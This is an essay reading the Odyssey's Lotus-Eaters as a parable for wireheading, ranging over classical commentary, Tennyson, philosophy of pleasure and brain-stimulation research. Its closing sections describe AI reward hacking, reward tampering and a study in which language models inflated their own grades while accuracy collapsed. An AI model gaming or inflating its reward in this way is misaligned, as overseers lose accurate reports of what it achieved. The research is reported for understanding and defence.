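# The Lotus-Eaters as a parable for wireheading and engagement optimization

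## What happens among the Lotus-Eaters in the Odyssey?

The Lotus-Eaters are a people in Book 9 of the *Odyssey*, the ancient Greek epic about Odysseus's voyage home from the Trojan War. Some of his crew taste the lotus and stop wanting to go home, and some writers on artificial intelligence now cite the episode as an early picture of a pleasure that displaces a person's goals. The story bears on two ideas from that field. Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the reward mechanism, in a brain or an AI system, instead of achieving what the reward should track. Engagement optimization means choosing what to show or say to maximize measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits.

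The episode fills only twenty-three lines, 9.82 to 9.104. Before it, in A. T. Murray's English translation of Homer's *Odyssey* (1919), Odysseus and his men raid the Cicones, who fight back and kill six men from each ship. A storm then shreds the sails, and the crews lie on shore for two days and nights, exhausted and grieving. They set out again, and Odysseus says he would have reached home unharmed if the waves, the current and a north wind had not driven him off course at Malea, a cape at the southern end of mainland Greece. Bad winds carry the ships for nine days, and on the tenth they reach the land of the Lotus-Eaters, "who eat a flowery food".

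The crews draw water and eat beside the ships. Odysseus then sends two men and a herald to find out who lives there. He calls the inhabitants men who eat bread, though nobody has seen them yet. *The Lotus Eaters. The Cyclopes*, a commentary by Thomas Van Nortwick and Rob Hardy for Dickinson College Commentaries, notes that this is a stock phrase for mortals but fits poorly for a people who live on lotus. Bread takes work to make, and the commentary traces its use as a symbol of human culture back to the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, in which a wild man first eats it on his way to the city. Van Nortwick and Hardy read Odysseus's crew as travelling the other way, out of the human world.

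The scouts mingle with the Lotus-Eaters, who do not plan to kill them and give them lotus to taste. Anyone who eats the "honey-sweet fruit" no longer wants to report back or return, and wants to stay and feed on lotus. (Homer does not say how many ate, but readers usually assume that all three scouts did.) Odysseus forces the weeping men back to the ships, drags them under the rowing benches and ties them up. He orders everyone else to board at once, in case another man eats lotus and forgets about going home. They sit down at their oars and row away.

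Homer does not explain how Odysseus found out what had happened when the three men he sent never reported back, how long the effect lasted, or whether the men were ever glad that he fetched them. The fleet sails on "grieved at heart", but Homer uses the same words when the ships leave the Cicones, so the phrase is weak evidence that anyone longed for the fruit.

### The details that later uses depend on

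The Lotus-Eaters are milder than most of the dangers in the poem. The next host Odysseus meets, the Cyclops Polyphemus, eats six of his men. The Lotus-Eaters offer strangers the food they eat themselves, and they don't lock anyone in or ask for anything in exchange. Odysseus is the only person in the episode who uses force. Homer doesn't describe the lotus harming the people who live on it. The fruit is dangerous to the scouts because they have a voyage to abandon, while the Lotus-Eaters are already at home.

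The men who eat the lotus lose the wish to bring back word as well as the wish to return, and line 95 mentions bringing back word first. Odysseus had sent them to learn what sort of place he had landed in, but the lotus, the one thing he needed to hear about, left them with no interest in telling him. From the beach he could not have known whether they were dead, delayed or enjoying themselves.

Homer describes the effect on the men's minds in two ways, which makes it harder to say exactly what happens to them. They no longer *wish* to return, and they *forget* the return (*nostos* in Greek). These conditions differ because a friend's reminder might be enough to get someone who had only forgotten his destination to set off again, but not someone who remembered it and had stopped caring.

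Murray's English has the men "forgetful of their homeward way", which makes forgetting sound like something that happened to them. In the Greek of lines 96 and 97, however, "to stay" and "to forget" are both infinitives that depend on *boulonto*, "they wanted", so the men now want to forget the return as well as to stay with the Lotus-Eaters. Five lines later, forgetting follows directly from eating, since Odysseus fears that a man may eat the lotus and forget his return. Even there, the notes in Dickinson College Commentaries gloss the verb as "to neglect, or forget", and a man can neglect his return while still remembering it.

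*Part I. Hour 10. The mind of Odysseus in the Homeric Odyssey*, from Harvard's Center for Hellenic Studies, takes the stronger view that the eaters lose all consciousness of home, and so cannot go back "because you no longer know what home is". The argument rests partly on word history. *Nostos* and *noos*, "mind" or "consciousness", both go back to a root that the Center interprets as "return to light and life", so losing one means losing the other. This may well be right about the poem's larger pattern, but it doesn't settle what three sailors under a rowing bench could remember. The verbs of wanting come first in the passage and govern the first mention of forgetting. This favours reading the episode as a preference change, an experience that alters what a person wants, with forgetting as an accompanying effect. But the wording allows both readings, and a modern writer who picks one goes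 beyond what Homer's text settles.

Van Nortwick and Hardy add a loss that the eaters would not notice. Heroes in Homer live for fame, and sailors who forget home will in turn be forgotten there. Dickinson College Commentaries call this threat "annihilating oblivion" and say it underlies all of Odysseus's adventures, including the violent ones.

Homer never says that the men are happy. The one pleasant word in the passage, "honey-sweet", describes the fruit, and the only feeling the eaters show is when they weep as Odysseus takes them away. Their tears show that they badly wanted to stay, but not that they enjoyed staying, since people also weep over losing things they crave but get little pleasure from. Retellings tend to add happiness. Salvo's *The Digital Odyssey*, a magazine article that moves from the temptations in the poem to chatbots, describes the lotus as an offer of "a life of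 bliss" without any further discomfort. A college edition of the passage, *The Odyssey (The Lotus Eaters)*, is more careful. Its study questions call the eaters "seemingly" blissful and then ask whether they are really happy. Many summaries of the myth also add sleep and dreamy apathy.

This account comes entirely from Odysseus, who did not eat the lotus. In Book 9 of Homer's *The Odyssey*, in Robert Fitzgerald's translation (1998), he tells it as part of a long story to Alcinous, a king who is entertaining him at a banquet. He can describe how the fruit changed the men's behaviour, but he infers their wishes from how they acted. He also has a reason to defend his decisions, because he commanded the crew and was the only one who got home. The eaters don't speak in Homer, but Alfred Tennyson's nineteenth-century poem "The Lotos-Eaters" gives their side.

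Odysseus only has to order the men who have not eaten the lotus back aboard, because they still want to go home. He ties up the men who have eaten it. In *The AI Odyssey*, an essay about AI in the newsletter Box of Amazing, the consultant Rahim Hirji writes that a man in this state "cannot be argued back onto the water, only carried". That is a reasonable guess, but we can't tell from the poem whether arguing would have worked, because Odysseus never tries it.

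Hirji is mainly interested in a different version of the story, Christopher Nolan's 2026 film of the *Odyssey*. By his account, the film cuts the Lotus-Eaters' island and has the goddess Calypso feed the flower to Odysseus himself, as a kindness, to spare him what he has been through. Hirji compares AI tools to this Calypso, and he thinks matching each monster to a modern vice, with the lotus as your phone, is too tidy. In the film as Box of Amazing describes it, the person who judges the lotus has tasted it, unlike in Homer's poem.

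### Ancient readings

The figurative use of the lotus is nearly as old as Greek prose. Herodotus, in his *Histories*, describes the Lotus-Eaters as a real people who live on a headland of the Libyan coast, eat only lotus fruit, and make wine from it. Within a few generations, two Athenian writers were applying the name figuratively to other people.

In 401 BC a Greek mercenary army was stranded deep inside the Persian empire. Cyrus, the prince who had hired it, was dead, and the Persians had seized its generals. In *Anabasis*, his account of the march home, the soldier Xenophon gives the speech he made to the troops. He told them to act as if they meant to settle where they were, because the Persian king would then gladly help them leave. But he worried that if the men once learned to live in idleness and luxury, in the company of tall and beautiful Persian women, they might, "like the lotus-eaters,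 forget our homeward way".

Xenophon's version differs from Homer's in several ways. There is no drug, and the men would forget about going home gradually, as they got used to ordinary comfort. "Lotus-eaters" now means the visitors who forget, not the hosts who feed them. Xenophon is also speaking to men who have not yet given in, as Odysseus does when he gives orders on the beach. He objects to luxury only if it would keep the soldiers from deciding for themselves whether to go home. He next proposes that the army return and tell the Greeks that they are poor by choice, since the needy among them could come out to Persia and be rich.

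Plato develops the idea further in the *Republic*, and his version comes closest to the modern worry. Socrates explains how the son of a thrifty, money-minded father becomes a man ruled by his appetites. The boy, who has had a narrow upbringing, gets a taste of "the honey of the drones" (idle spendthrifts) and falls in with people who can supply every kind of pleasure. His family scolds him, and order returns for a time. But new appetites grow in secret and eventually seize the citadel of his soul, which they find empty of studies and true principles. He then goes back to "those Lotus-eaters" (560c) and lives with them openly.

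The next step has no counterpart in Homer. In Plato's image, boastful opinions now hold the fortress and shut its gates against the advice of older friends. The young man comes to call reverence folly, self-restraint unmanliness, insolence good breeding, and shamelessness courage. Besides his goal, he has now lost the standards by which he could have seen that anything was wrong, so if anyone asks whether he is better off, he will confidently say yes. Plato's Lotus-Eaters are also worse than Homer's. They are "fierce and cunning" purveyors of pleasure, while Homer's are hospitable people who eat a strange food. But Plato allows for a partial recovery. If the young man is lucky and the wildest period doesn't last too long, he lets some of the exiled virtues back in as he grows older, though he still treats all his pleasures as equals.

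The most explicit allegory comes much later, in *Homeric Problems* by Heraclitus, who is not the early philosopher of the same name. David Konstan, who edited the work with Donald Russell in 2005, tentatively dates him to about AD 100. Heraclitus set out to clear Homer of impiety by showing that the offensive or fantastic passages mean something else. In chapter 70 he assigns a vice or a virtue to each stop in Odysseus's wanderings. The Cyclops is anger and the whirlpool Charybdis is extravagance. The land of the Lotus-Eaters is pleasure, and "Odysseus sails staunchly past it". The Greek adverb translated as "staunchly" is *enkratōs*, "with self-control", which Sententiae Antiquae's *Odysseus' Wanderings As Allegory* (2023) translates as "in perfect control".

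In Homer, Odysseus lands rather than sailing past, takes on water, has a meal, and sends out scouts. Heraclitus draws his lesson about self-control by leaving out the landing and the men who ate the lotus. He does mention the crew when he discusses the enchantress Circe, whose drink he also reads as pleasure, calling them "a foolish band" and blaming their gluttony. But self-control saves nobody in Homer's version of the lotus episode. No one is said to have offered Odysseus the fruit, the men who eat it can no longer control themselves, and the others escape because Odysseus hurries them off before they can try it.

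*The AI Odyssey* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article about why people fear their own use of chatbots, describes Aristotle's scale of character. At the top is temperance, in which a person already wants the right things. Next is *enkrateia*, in which the person feels temptation but reason wins. Below that is *akrasia*, in which desire wins even though the person knows better. At the bottom is *akolasia*, indulgence so habitual that the person no longer registers it as a temptation. Lichtenberg's example from the *Odyssey* is the Sirens, whose song Odysseus hears while tied to the mast, and the article never mentions the lotus. Homer's scouts would belong near the bottom of the scale, since they show no sign of a better judgment resisting their desire. But they get there after one taste of the lotus, whereas people move down Aristotle's scale through years of repetition.

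## Would the men have been wrong to stay?

Nobody in the *Odyssey* argues for staying with the Lotus-Eaters, but the crew do in Tennyson's *The Lotos-eaters*. After forty-five lines of narrative, they sing an eight-part "Choric Song" about why they should not go home. The poem first came out in December 1832, in a volume that, as *The Early Poems of Alfred Lord Tennyson* notes, has 1833 on its title page. Tennyson revised it heavily for his 1842 collection.

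Tennyson changes the set-up before the song begins. Odysseus, unnamed, calls out "Courage!" in the first line, promises that the wave will soon carry them ashore, and then drops out of the poem. The Lotos-eaters come down to the ship with branches and offer fruit to every man, and no one sober stands by to drag anyone away. Tennyson's men also remember home, a point Homer's wording leaves open. They find that "sweet it was to dream of Fatherland, / Of child, and wife, and slave", but they can't face the sea and the oar.

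### The men's case

The men's first complaint is about work. They sing that everything else in nature rests, and only human beings, "the first of things", go from one sorrow to the next without a break. A leaf grows and "takes no care", an apple ripens and drops, and a flower has no toil. The comparison is weak, since the flower is "fast-rooted" and has no home elsewhere. But the men's exhaustion is real, because they fought a ten-year war and have been at the mercy of the weather ever since.

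In the fourth part the men turn to death, which ends all labour anyway: "ah, why / Should life all labour be?" They say time takes everything away, so they see no pleasure in fighting evil and no peace in "ever climbing up the climbing wave". But if nothing is worth doing because nothing lasts, then lying on a beach isn't worth doing either. The men come close to admitting this when they ask for "long rest or death", as if either would do. A more modest version of their argument still holds, which is that men with limited years left can reasonably ask how many of them to spend rowing.

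The sixth part is about the men's homes. The men still love the memory of their wives, but they suppose that their hearths are cold, that their sons have inherited, and that they would come back "like ghosts to trouble joy". Or else, they suppose, the island's princes have used up their property while a minstrel sings about Troy as something half forgotten.

The men's fear that others have taken over at home is the one part of their case that a reader can check against Homer. In the *Odyssey*, young nobles do take over Odysseus's house, eat his livestock and court his wife. But they have been there for only about three years when he returns, and he meets the Lotus-Eaters in the first year of a ten-year voyage, so nobody had moved in when the men would have been singing. Their fear comes true later, largely because Odysseus stays away so long, which makes it a poor reason for staying away.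 The men also say that if there is trouble in Ithaca, they would rather "let what is broken so remain". They never consider that trouble at home would give their families a reason to want them back.

In the last part of the poem, the men propose an oath to live in the hollow land "like Gods together, careless of mankind". They picture the gods lying beside their nectar and smiling as they look down on famine, plague, burning towns, sinking ships and "praying hands". The prayers reach the gods as a mournful song, "a tale of little meaning tho' the words are strong", from an "ill-used race of men" who plough and sow until they die. The mariners want to live like these gods, but until that afternoon they were on a ship themselves, and the gods would have smiled at them too. They are promising to ignore in others the tiredness that may have won them the reader's sympathy.

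### What the revision changed, and how critics took it

The first version, *The Lotus-Eaters* (1832), already has the complaints about toil and death, but not the stanza about changed homes or the gods. After a few lines about the lotus blooming, it describes a tusked sea-horse, a narwhal, bleating ewes, a leaping lizard and a heavy melon that "sleeps", and the men announce that they will stay "till the Lotos fail". In *Revising*, Holcombe (2012) treats the rewriting mainly as better craft, noting for instance that the men give up rowing with an oar they called shattered a few lines earlier. The rewriting also improves the men's argument. In 1832 they want to stay because they are tired and the place is pleasant, and the 1842 version adds views about what they owe to the people at home and to the rest of mankind, which a reader can dispute.

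John Wilson Croker, a politician and critic, reviewed the first version for the *Quarterly Review* in spring 1833. In the review, which the journal has republished as *John Wilson Croker on Alfred Tennyson*, he calls the mariners "a kind of classical opium-eaters" and says that they must have "made pretty free with the intoxicating fruit". He presumes that Tennyson is a dreamy lotus-eater himself. He mistakenly refers readers to Homer for how the men got home, since in Homer none of them do. The review is mocking throughout, but it contains a serious objection, that we needn't weigh the arguments of people who are drugged. This objection works better against the version Croker reviewed than against the revision, because a sober man could also worry that his family has moved on, and the lotus doesn't make that worry false.

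The critic James Kincaid, writing in 1975 about the revised poem, thought the reader has a harder time than either Ulysses or the mariners, since they can at least choose. In the introduction to his book, reprinted on the Victorian Web, he describes this as Tennyson's usual kind of irony, in which the poet sets up two responses that the reader feels with equal force and can't reconcile. That fits the revised ending well, because Tennyson leaves the choice to the reader. He makes rest attractive for well over a hundred lines, associates it with gods who smile at shipwrecks, and never brings Ulysses back to overrule the mariners.

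### Horkheimer and Adorno

The German philosophers Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) reject both the lotus and Odysseus's ban on it. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, they read the *Odyssey* as an early history of the modern self, which survives by mastering nature and denying its own desires. They concede that the lotus does the men no bodily harm, threatens them only with forgetfulness and loss of will, and offers a life without labour or struggle. They compare it to the narcotics that have helped "subordinate classes" endure unbearable conditions.

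They call what the eaters get "only an illusion of bliss, a dull aimless vegetating", and at best a lack of awareness of unhappiness. Real happiness, in their view, "contains truth within itself" and comes about when people remove suffering. Their verdict rests on that definition, not on anything Homer reports. Shmugliakov (2025) observes in *Lotus and Pharmakon* that, on their account, the happiness of forgetting oneself is "by definition happiness without truth". Defenders of engineered happiness, such as the philosopher David Pearce, think a good feeling is good whatever its cause, so they have no reason to accept that definition.

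Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that Odysseus is right to refuse a life among the Lotus-Eaters. He stands for the Lotus-Eaters' own cause, "the realization of utopia through historical work", which they would never bring about by lingering in a picture of bliss. But he acts on it by force, and his action "reasserts domination". The men he drags under the benches will have to sit on them again and row. So the drug and the ban on it have much the same effect on the people at the bottom, since the drug helps them bear the work and the ban sends them back to it.

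This is a sharper criticism of Odysseus than anything in Tennyson, whose captain has vanished by the time his men complain. It is less convincing about what the men are being rescued for. Shmugliakov notes that nobody in Homer's story, including the crew, is struggling towards a utopia. They are sailing back to an island where Odysseus is king. Shmugliakov also asks who could call on people to give up false happiness, since those enjoying it are unlikely to do so. In practice the call comes from whoever is in charge, who may have something to gain from it, as Odysseus does because he needs rowers.

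### Two rankings of the same two places

Even a disinterested captain would have trouble deciding what was good for these men, because the lotus had changed what they wanted. Suppose a sailor rates home 10 and the island 2 before eating the lotus, then rates home 0 and the island 8 afterwards.

| When he judges | Home | Island | What his ranking supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before eating | 10 | 2 | Going home |
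| After eating | 0 | 8 | Staying |

The sailor's rankings before and after eating each give a clear answer, and both are his own. Nothing in the story shows that a point before eating measures the same amount of good as a point afterwards, so comparing the two best outcomes, 10 and 8, doesn't establish that a man who never eats and gets home does better than an eater who stays. The comparison would also have an awkward result if the island scored 12 after eating, because it would imply that we should feed lotus to every sailor, including those who rate the island 2 and want no part of it.

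By these ratings, the case for keeping men away from the lotus is much better than the case for dragging them off it. Odysseus protected the only ranking the other men had when he hurried them aboard before they could taste the fruit, but he forced an outcome now rated 0 on the men who had eaten when he tied them up. Homer doesn't say whether the lotus wears off. If it does so after a week, these men go back to rating home 10 and have reason to thank him. If it never does, he has taken them from a place they rate 8 to a place they will always rate 0, and the people who gain are their families and captain.

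The sailor also has to reach home to get his 10. If death at sea counts as 0, the voyage is worth taking, even by his original ranking, only if his chance of arriving is better than one in five. None of the crew gets home. The Cyclops eats six of them, the giant Laestrygonians destroy eleven of the twelve ships, the monster Scylla snatches six more men, and Zeus wrecks the last ship after its crew eat the sun god's cattle. Odysseus couldn't have known this on the beach, so his decision to leave may still have been reasonable. In hindsight, though, a scout who stayed would probably have been better off by the standards he held before he tasted the lotus.

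### Why not ask someone who has tried both?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. He doesn't discuss the lotus, but the scouts seem like ideal judges by his test. They have known both home and the fruit, and as far as Homer tells us, they all want to stay. Odysseus has never tasted the lotus, so his opinion doesn't count under the test.

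Tasting the lotus qualifies the scouts as judges but also changes how they judge, as if one wine in a competition numbed the tongue to all the others. Mill saw part of this problem. He thought that people who sink into lower pleasures have often lost the capacity to enjoy higher ones, and he trusted only judges who remain equally open to both. That rule disqualifies the scouts, and Odysseus was already disqualified, so the test has no judges left. The rule also requires us to know that an eater has lost his ability to value home, when he might say that he has found out how little it was worth. To choose between those descriptions, we must already have decided which life is better, which the test was supposed to determine.

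A man who had eaten the lotus, recovered and then compared the two states would be a better witness. But recovery changes his judgment as well, so his preference for home might only show that his old desires had returned.

### The experience machine

Philosophers usually discuss pleasure without achievement through a different example, Robert Nozick's experience machine. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) uses Nozick's own words to describe a machine that can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. Once inside, you won't remember having plugged in. Hedonism about well-being holds that only pleasure and pain make people's lives go well or badly for them. If so, life in the machine would be the best available, or tied for best. Nozick expects readers to find that it isn't, and concludes that hedonism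 is false.

Neither Nozick's argument nor Bramble's discussion of it mentions Homer, and the lotus works differently. The machine would leave a homesick sailor's desire alone and give him a false experience of satisfying it, so that he believed he was walking up the beach at Ithaca. Homer's lotus gives the men no false beliefs that we know of. They see the real shore, eat real fruit, and stop wanting Ithaca. (Tennyson's lotus comes closer to the machine, since a friend's voice sounds thin, "as voices from the grave".)

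The view that a life goes well when people get what they want can explain what is wrong with the machine, because the sailor wanted to be in Ithaca and isn't. It has more trouble with the lotus-eater, who wants fruit and gets it, unless the wishes he used to have still count. Nozick would say they needn't count, because he held that contact with reality matters whether or not we desire it. But the lotus-eater has contact with reality, so that reply doesn't show what he is missing.

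A leading criticism of Nozick is that our reluctance to plug in may be a bias towards the way things are now. Critics reverse the case and find that many people say they would stay if they learned they were already in a machine and someone offered to unplug them. Bramble replies that Nozick doesn't need people's choices as evidence. We can ask directly whether a life in the machine is best for the person living it, and most people still think it isn't. That seems right, but the same bias could be shaping this judgment too, as Bramble acknowledges other critics have argued. The reversed case also matters for the weeping scouts. If people whose desires nobody has altered would want to stay in a machine because they are used to it, then wanting to stay in a place is weak evidence that it is good for you.

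In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp makes a different objection. He imagines a machine in which many people share one virtual world, where they form friendships, make choices and climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much skill and planning as the real one. It is hard to see what they lack, so he thinks the experience machine has distracted from the real issue, whether anything besides pleasure is good for us. The lotus is arguably a better example for that issue, because it leaves the men in the real world but takes away their interest in their families and in finishing what they set out to do.

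### Tied up by request

Later in the poem, the crew tie up Odysseus himself. Circe warns him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them bind him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. This is a commitment device, a restriction that people place on their own later choices, as some now do with time limits on their apps. When he does beg, the crew override what he wants at that moment, on his orders.

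The scouts gave no such order, because nobody had warned them about the lotus. Odysseus could say that they would have asked to be tied up if they had known, and he may well be right, since they had been trying to get home. But he is guessing at their consent, and he benefits from the guess. The Sirens' effect also ends when the ship is out of earshot, so once Odysseus is untied he agrees with his earlier order. Homer never reports that the scouts later agreed with him.

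Shmugliakov also contrasts who gets the pleasure in the two episodes. With the Sirens, Odysseus listens from the mast while his men row and hear nothing. Among the Lotus-Eaters, the men have the pleasure, and Odysseus refuses it for himself and forbids it to them. He decides in both episodes who may be tempted and who has to row.

Tennyson's mariners also try to bind themselves, but to staying. "Let us swear an oath," they sing, "and keep it with an equal mind." They would not need an oath if they were sure they had stopped wanting to go home.

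## Is eating the lotus the same as wireheading?

Around April 2012, readers of an online forum were arguing about a comic strip with a badly programmed AI in it when one of them complained about the word "wireheading". It hid the fact, this reader thought, that moral philosophers had been discussing the problem for a couple of thousand years. Another suggested "lotus-eating" as the classical alternative. Someone else then searched for the phrase, found that moral philosophy hardly used it, and thought that the experience machine was much closer to what "wireheading" meant. (Yet another reader turned up a few books that did use it.)

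The objection applies to modern philosophers but not to Plato, who mentions the Lotus-Eaters in the Republic just as the young man he is describing gives in to his appetites. A rare word can still be the right one, and whether this one is depends on how stimulation through a wire in the brain affects an animal.

### The rat and the lever

An article in The Conversation traces "wirehead" to Larry Niven's 1969 science fiction story "Death by Ecstasy", and *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012) also credits Niven's fiction. The experiment behind the word is older. In 1953 the psychologist James Olds was in Montreal, learning to implant electrodes in rats' brains. He was aiming for the midbrain, but his first electrode ended up well forward of it, according to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015). Olds put the rat on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. If he did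 so when the rat was in a particular corner, it tended to go back there, and when he changed the spot, the rat's preference changed too.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported an experiment in which rats controlled electric current to their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. For three hours, each press of a lever delivered current, and then for 30 minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If it pressed more with the current on, they considered the stimulated site rewarding. At some other sites the rats avoided the current, and at many it made no difference.

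The strongest effects came from the septal area, just above the hypothalamus. Rats with electrodes there responded more than 75% of the time with the current on and less than 22% with it off, according to SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*. The Conversation reports a rate of 1,920 presses an hour, about one every two seconds.

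In many retellings, the rats press until they die. Alexey Turchin and a coauthor, who have written about wireheading as a risk to civilization, say the 1954 rats eventually died from exhaustion. The Conversation says none did, and that the evidence of self-starvation came later, notably from a 1971 study. Its account is more likely to be right, since a rat wouldn't starve in a three-hour session.

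The half hour without current matters more for the comparison with Homer, because the rats mostly stopped pressing the lever once it stopped working. They seem to have preferred the stimulation to other activities only while they could get it. Homer's men still want the lotus when they can no longer have it, and they weep as Odysseus forces them back to the ships. But Homer describes only the few minutes after that, and a rat might also have looked upset for the first few minutes after the current stopped.

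### Wanting and liking

When Olds did his work, Norgren notes, psychologists used "reinforcement" to mean reward, and reward meant pleasure. They therefore assumed that a rat that worked hard for electric current enjoyed it. Later neuroscientists doubted this, and some think the rats may have felt craving without enjoyment. Lever pressing measures how hard an animal will work for something, which is evidence of wanting. Researchers need a separate measure to find out whether the animal also likes what it gets.

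They found one in faces. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay that reviews this research, explains that rats and human infants both lick their lips at sugar water and gape at bitter water. Hungry rats lick their lips more at sweet tastes than full ones do, much as people enjoy food more when they are hungry. With that measure, researchers could change one process and see whether the other moved:

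- Mice with raised levels of the brain chemical dopamine work harder for sweet food and resist distractions better, but don't show more liking when they get it.
- People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone.
- Drugs that block dopamine reduce people's wanting for cocaine and amphetamine, while the pleasure of taking them persists.
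- Rats deprived of salt for the first time in their lives wanted very salty water at once, although they had never experienced it as pleasant.

Wanting and liking usually go together, which is why people confuse them. The essay concludes that we want more than pleasure. One reader objected that a good machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. The objection is sound, because the experiments show that there are two processes to stimulate but don't settle whether anything else in life matters.

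Homer reports what the scouts want but never says they are happy. If the lotus has to act on one of the two processes, the evidence in the poem favours wanting. The blissful lotus-eater of later retellings is closer to the popular idea of the rat.

But a stronger craving explains only part of what happens to the men. The mice with extra dopamine suggest that a sailor who craved the lotus badly enough would treat home as a distraction to resist, though he would still want to go home a little. In Homer, the men lose the wish to return. These experiments don't show a wire or a chemical removing one particular long-held goal, so in this respect the lotus does more than the electrode.

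Turchin and his coauthor quote a 1986 report by Portenoy and colleagues that shows the difference. It describes a woman who had an electrode implanted for intractable pain and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She came to use the stimulator all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, and each time she soon demanded it back. This is hedonic capture, in which a pleasure or craving displaces the goals a person had before. But unlike Homer's scouts, she kept enough of her old goals to ask for help, as Odysseus did before he heard the Sirens.

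### Would happier people stop rowing?

David Pearce wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology. When the interviewer Adam Ford raised the lotus-eaters, Pearce answered that passive bliss is only one kind of happiness and that motivation and pleasure can vary independently. He added that raising a person's hedonic set-point, the level of well-being they usually return to, need not erase their existing values.

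The research on wanting and liking supports his claim about motivation, at least over the length of an experiment. The claim about values is harder to establish. Plenty of cheerful people have ambitions and go home to their families, so a high set-point and lasting goals can clearly coexist. That doesn't tell us what would happen to the goals of a gloomy person whose set-point somebody raised at forty. Still, Pearce is describing something different from Homer's fruit. His sailor would want Ithaca as much as ever and be happier at the oar. (Horkheimer and Adorno would have had a complaint about that sailor too, since a contented rower suits the captain very well.)

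*Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay from the website wireheading.com, argues that the rat has given engineered happiness a bad reputation. It says that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively when wired. Turchin and his coauthor mention experiments with a similar result, in which depressed patients used the current only while they were depressed. The woman with the electrode may also fit this pattern, because she was already in severe pain. Homer's crew may fit it too, because they had been lying on a beach, exhausted and grieving, not long before they met the Lotus-Eaters. The psychiatrist Robert Heath's experiments in the 1960s fit less well. His patients could press a button to stimulate their own brains, and they described extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. Their illnesses and Heath's questionable methods make it hard to say what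 healthy people would do.

Pearce also claims that natural selection works against wireheading, because people absorbed in it would have few children. Turchin and his coauthor say something similar about animals, whose reward systems are well protected in the wild, perhaps because species that could stimulate themselves died out. They are much less reassured about humans, arguing that wireheading is not self-limiting. Drugs can lose their effect as the user builds up tolerance, but electrical stimulation acts on neurons directly and need not lose its effect. They also expect new methods to spread as knowledge alone, with no supply chain for the police to cut. One of their examples is the opioid-producing yeast that researchers created in 2015. Such methods could lower birth rates and lead people to neglect their health, contributing to population decline, but they think stimulation alone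 is very unlikely to cause extinction.

Both arguments can be right, because they are about different stretches of time. Selection takes generations, and works only if differences in how easily people succumb are inherited. A cheap new method might spread in a few years. So selection is a reason to expect that some people would be left to recover, but there could still be a decline in the meantime. That decline is speculative, though. Turchin and his coauthor put the cost of implanting electrodes at $30,000 to $50,000, and they concede that societies have so far coped with addictions, which either spread slowly or affect a small part of the population.

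Homer's Lotus-Eaters are an awkward example for either side. They live on lotus, yet they are a settled people, well enough to welcome strangers.

### Three ways for an AI system to go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called the reward signal, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The number stands in for something the designers want, but the system can score well without achieving it. The Conversation's example is an AI that researchers trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. It earned reward for picking up items along the course, so it learned to skid in an endless circle collecting them and never finished the race.

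Many researchers would not call this wireheading, though the article does. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) reserves the term for an agent that interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. The boat earned its reward by collecting the items, but the designers had rewarded the wrong thing. Researchers usually call that reward hacking, and the paper treats wireheading as a special case of it that needs a different remedy. A better-written reward would have fixed the boat's behavior, but an agent that can tamper with its reward signal will get around even a well-written reward, so designers have to keep it from accessing the signal.

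In a third kind of failure, the system comes to pursue something else. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes one version, in which training a language model on people's ratings of its answers can reinforce an unwanted tendency, such as promoting a brand or a political line. The model isn't trying to get more reward, and it need not know that it is being trained. This failure is the most like the change in Homer's scouts, and it requires no pleasure or craving.

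### Letting a model mark its own work

Africa and Ting tested the narrow kind of wireheading on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. During 500 rounds of training, the models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories. In the control condition, reward came from an outside score of the answer. In a second condition, which they called "honest", the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward.

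When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under outside scoring, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The gap between grade and accuracy reached 0.92 on summaries, compared with roughly 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Some of the gap on summaries was ordinary overconfidence, because models whose grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The remaining 0.37 or so is the effect of basing the reward on the models' own grades. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the sums right, so a system can wirehead and still perform its task.

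The paper also gives a short proof that a reward maximizer will cheat under these conditions. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a manipulating action is always available and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, which is also less than 1. Manipulating forever is then worth 1/(1 − γ), while working honestly once and doing as well as possible from then on is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). Manipulating is therefore worth more by at least 1 − *r*. For example, if *r* is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the totals are 10 and at most 9.2.

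The conclusion depends mostly on its assumptions, which include a perfect cheat that is always available and never punished. The experiment is also less like a rat pressing a lever than its title suggests. In the self-graded condition, the reward didn't depend on the quality of the summary, so a model that gave itself full marks was doing exactly what it was trained to do. This could equally be called a badly specified task. As far as anyone can tell, Llama didn't abandon a goal of its own either, since it was the experimenters who wanted good summaries.

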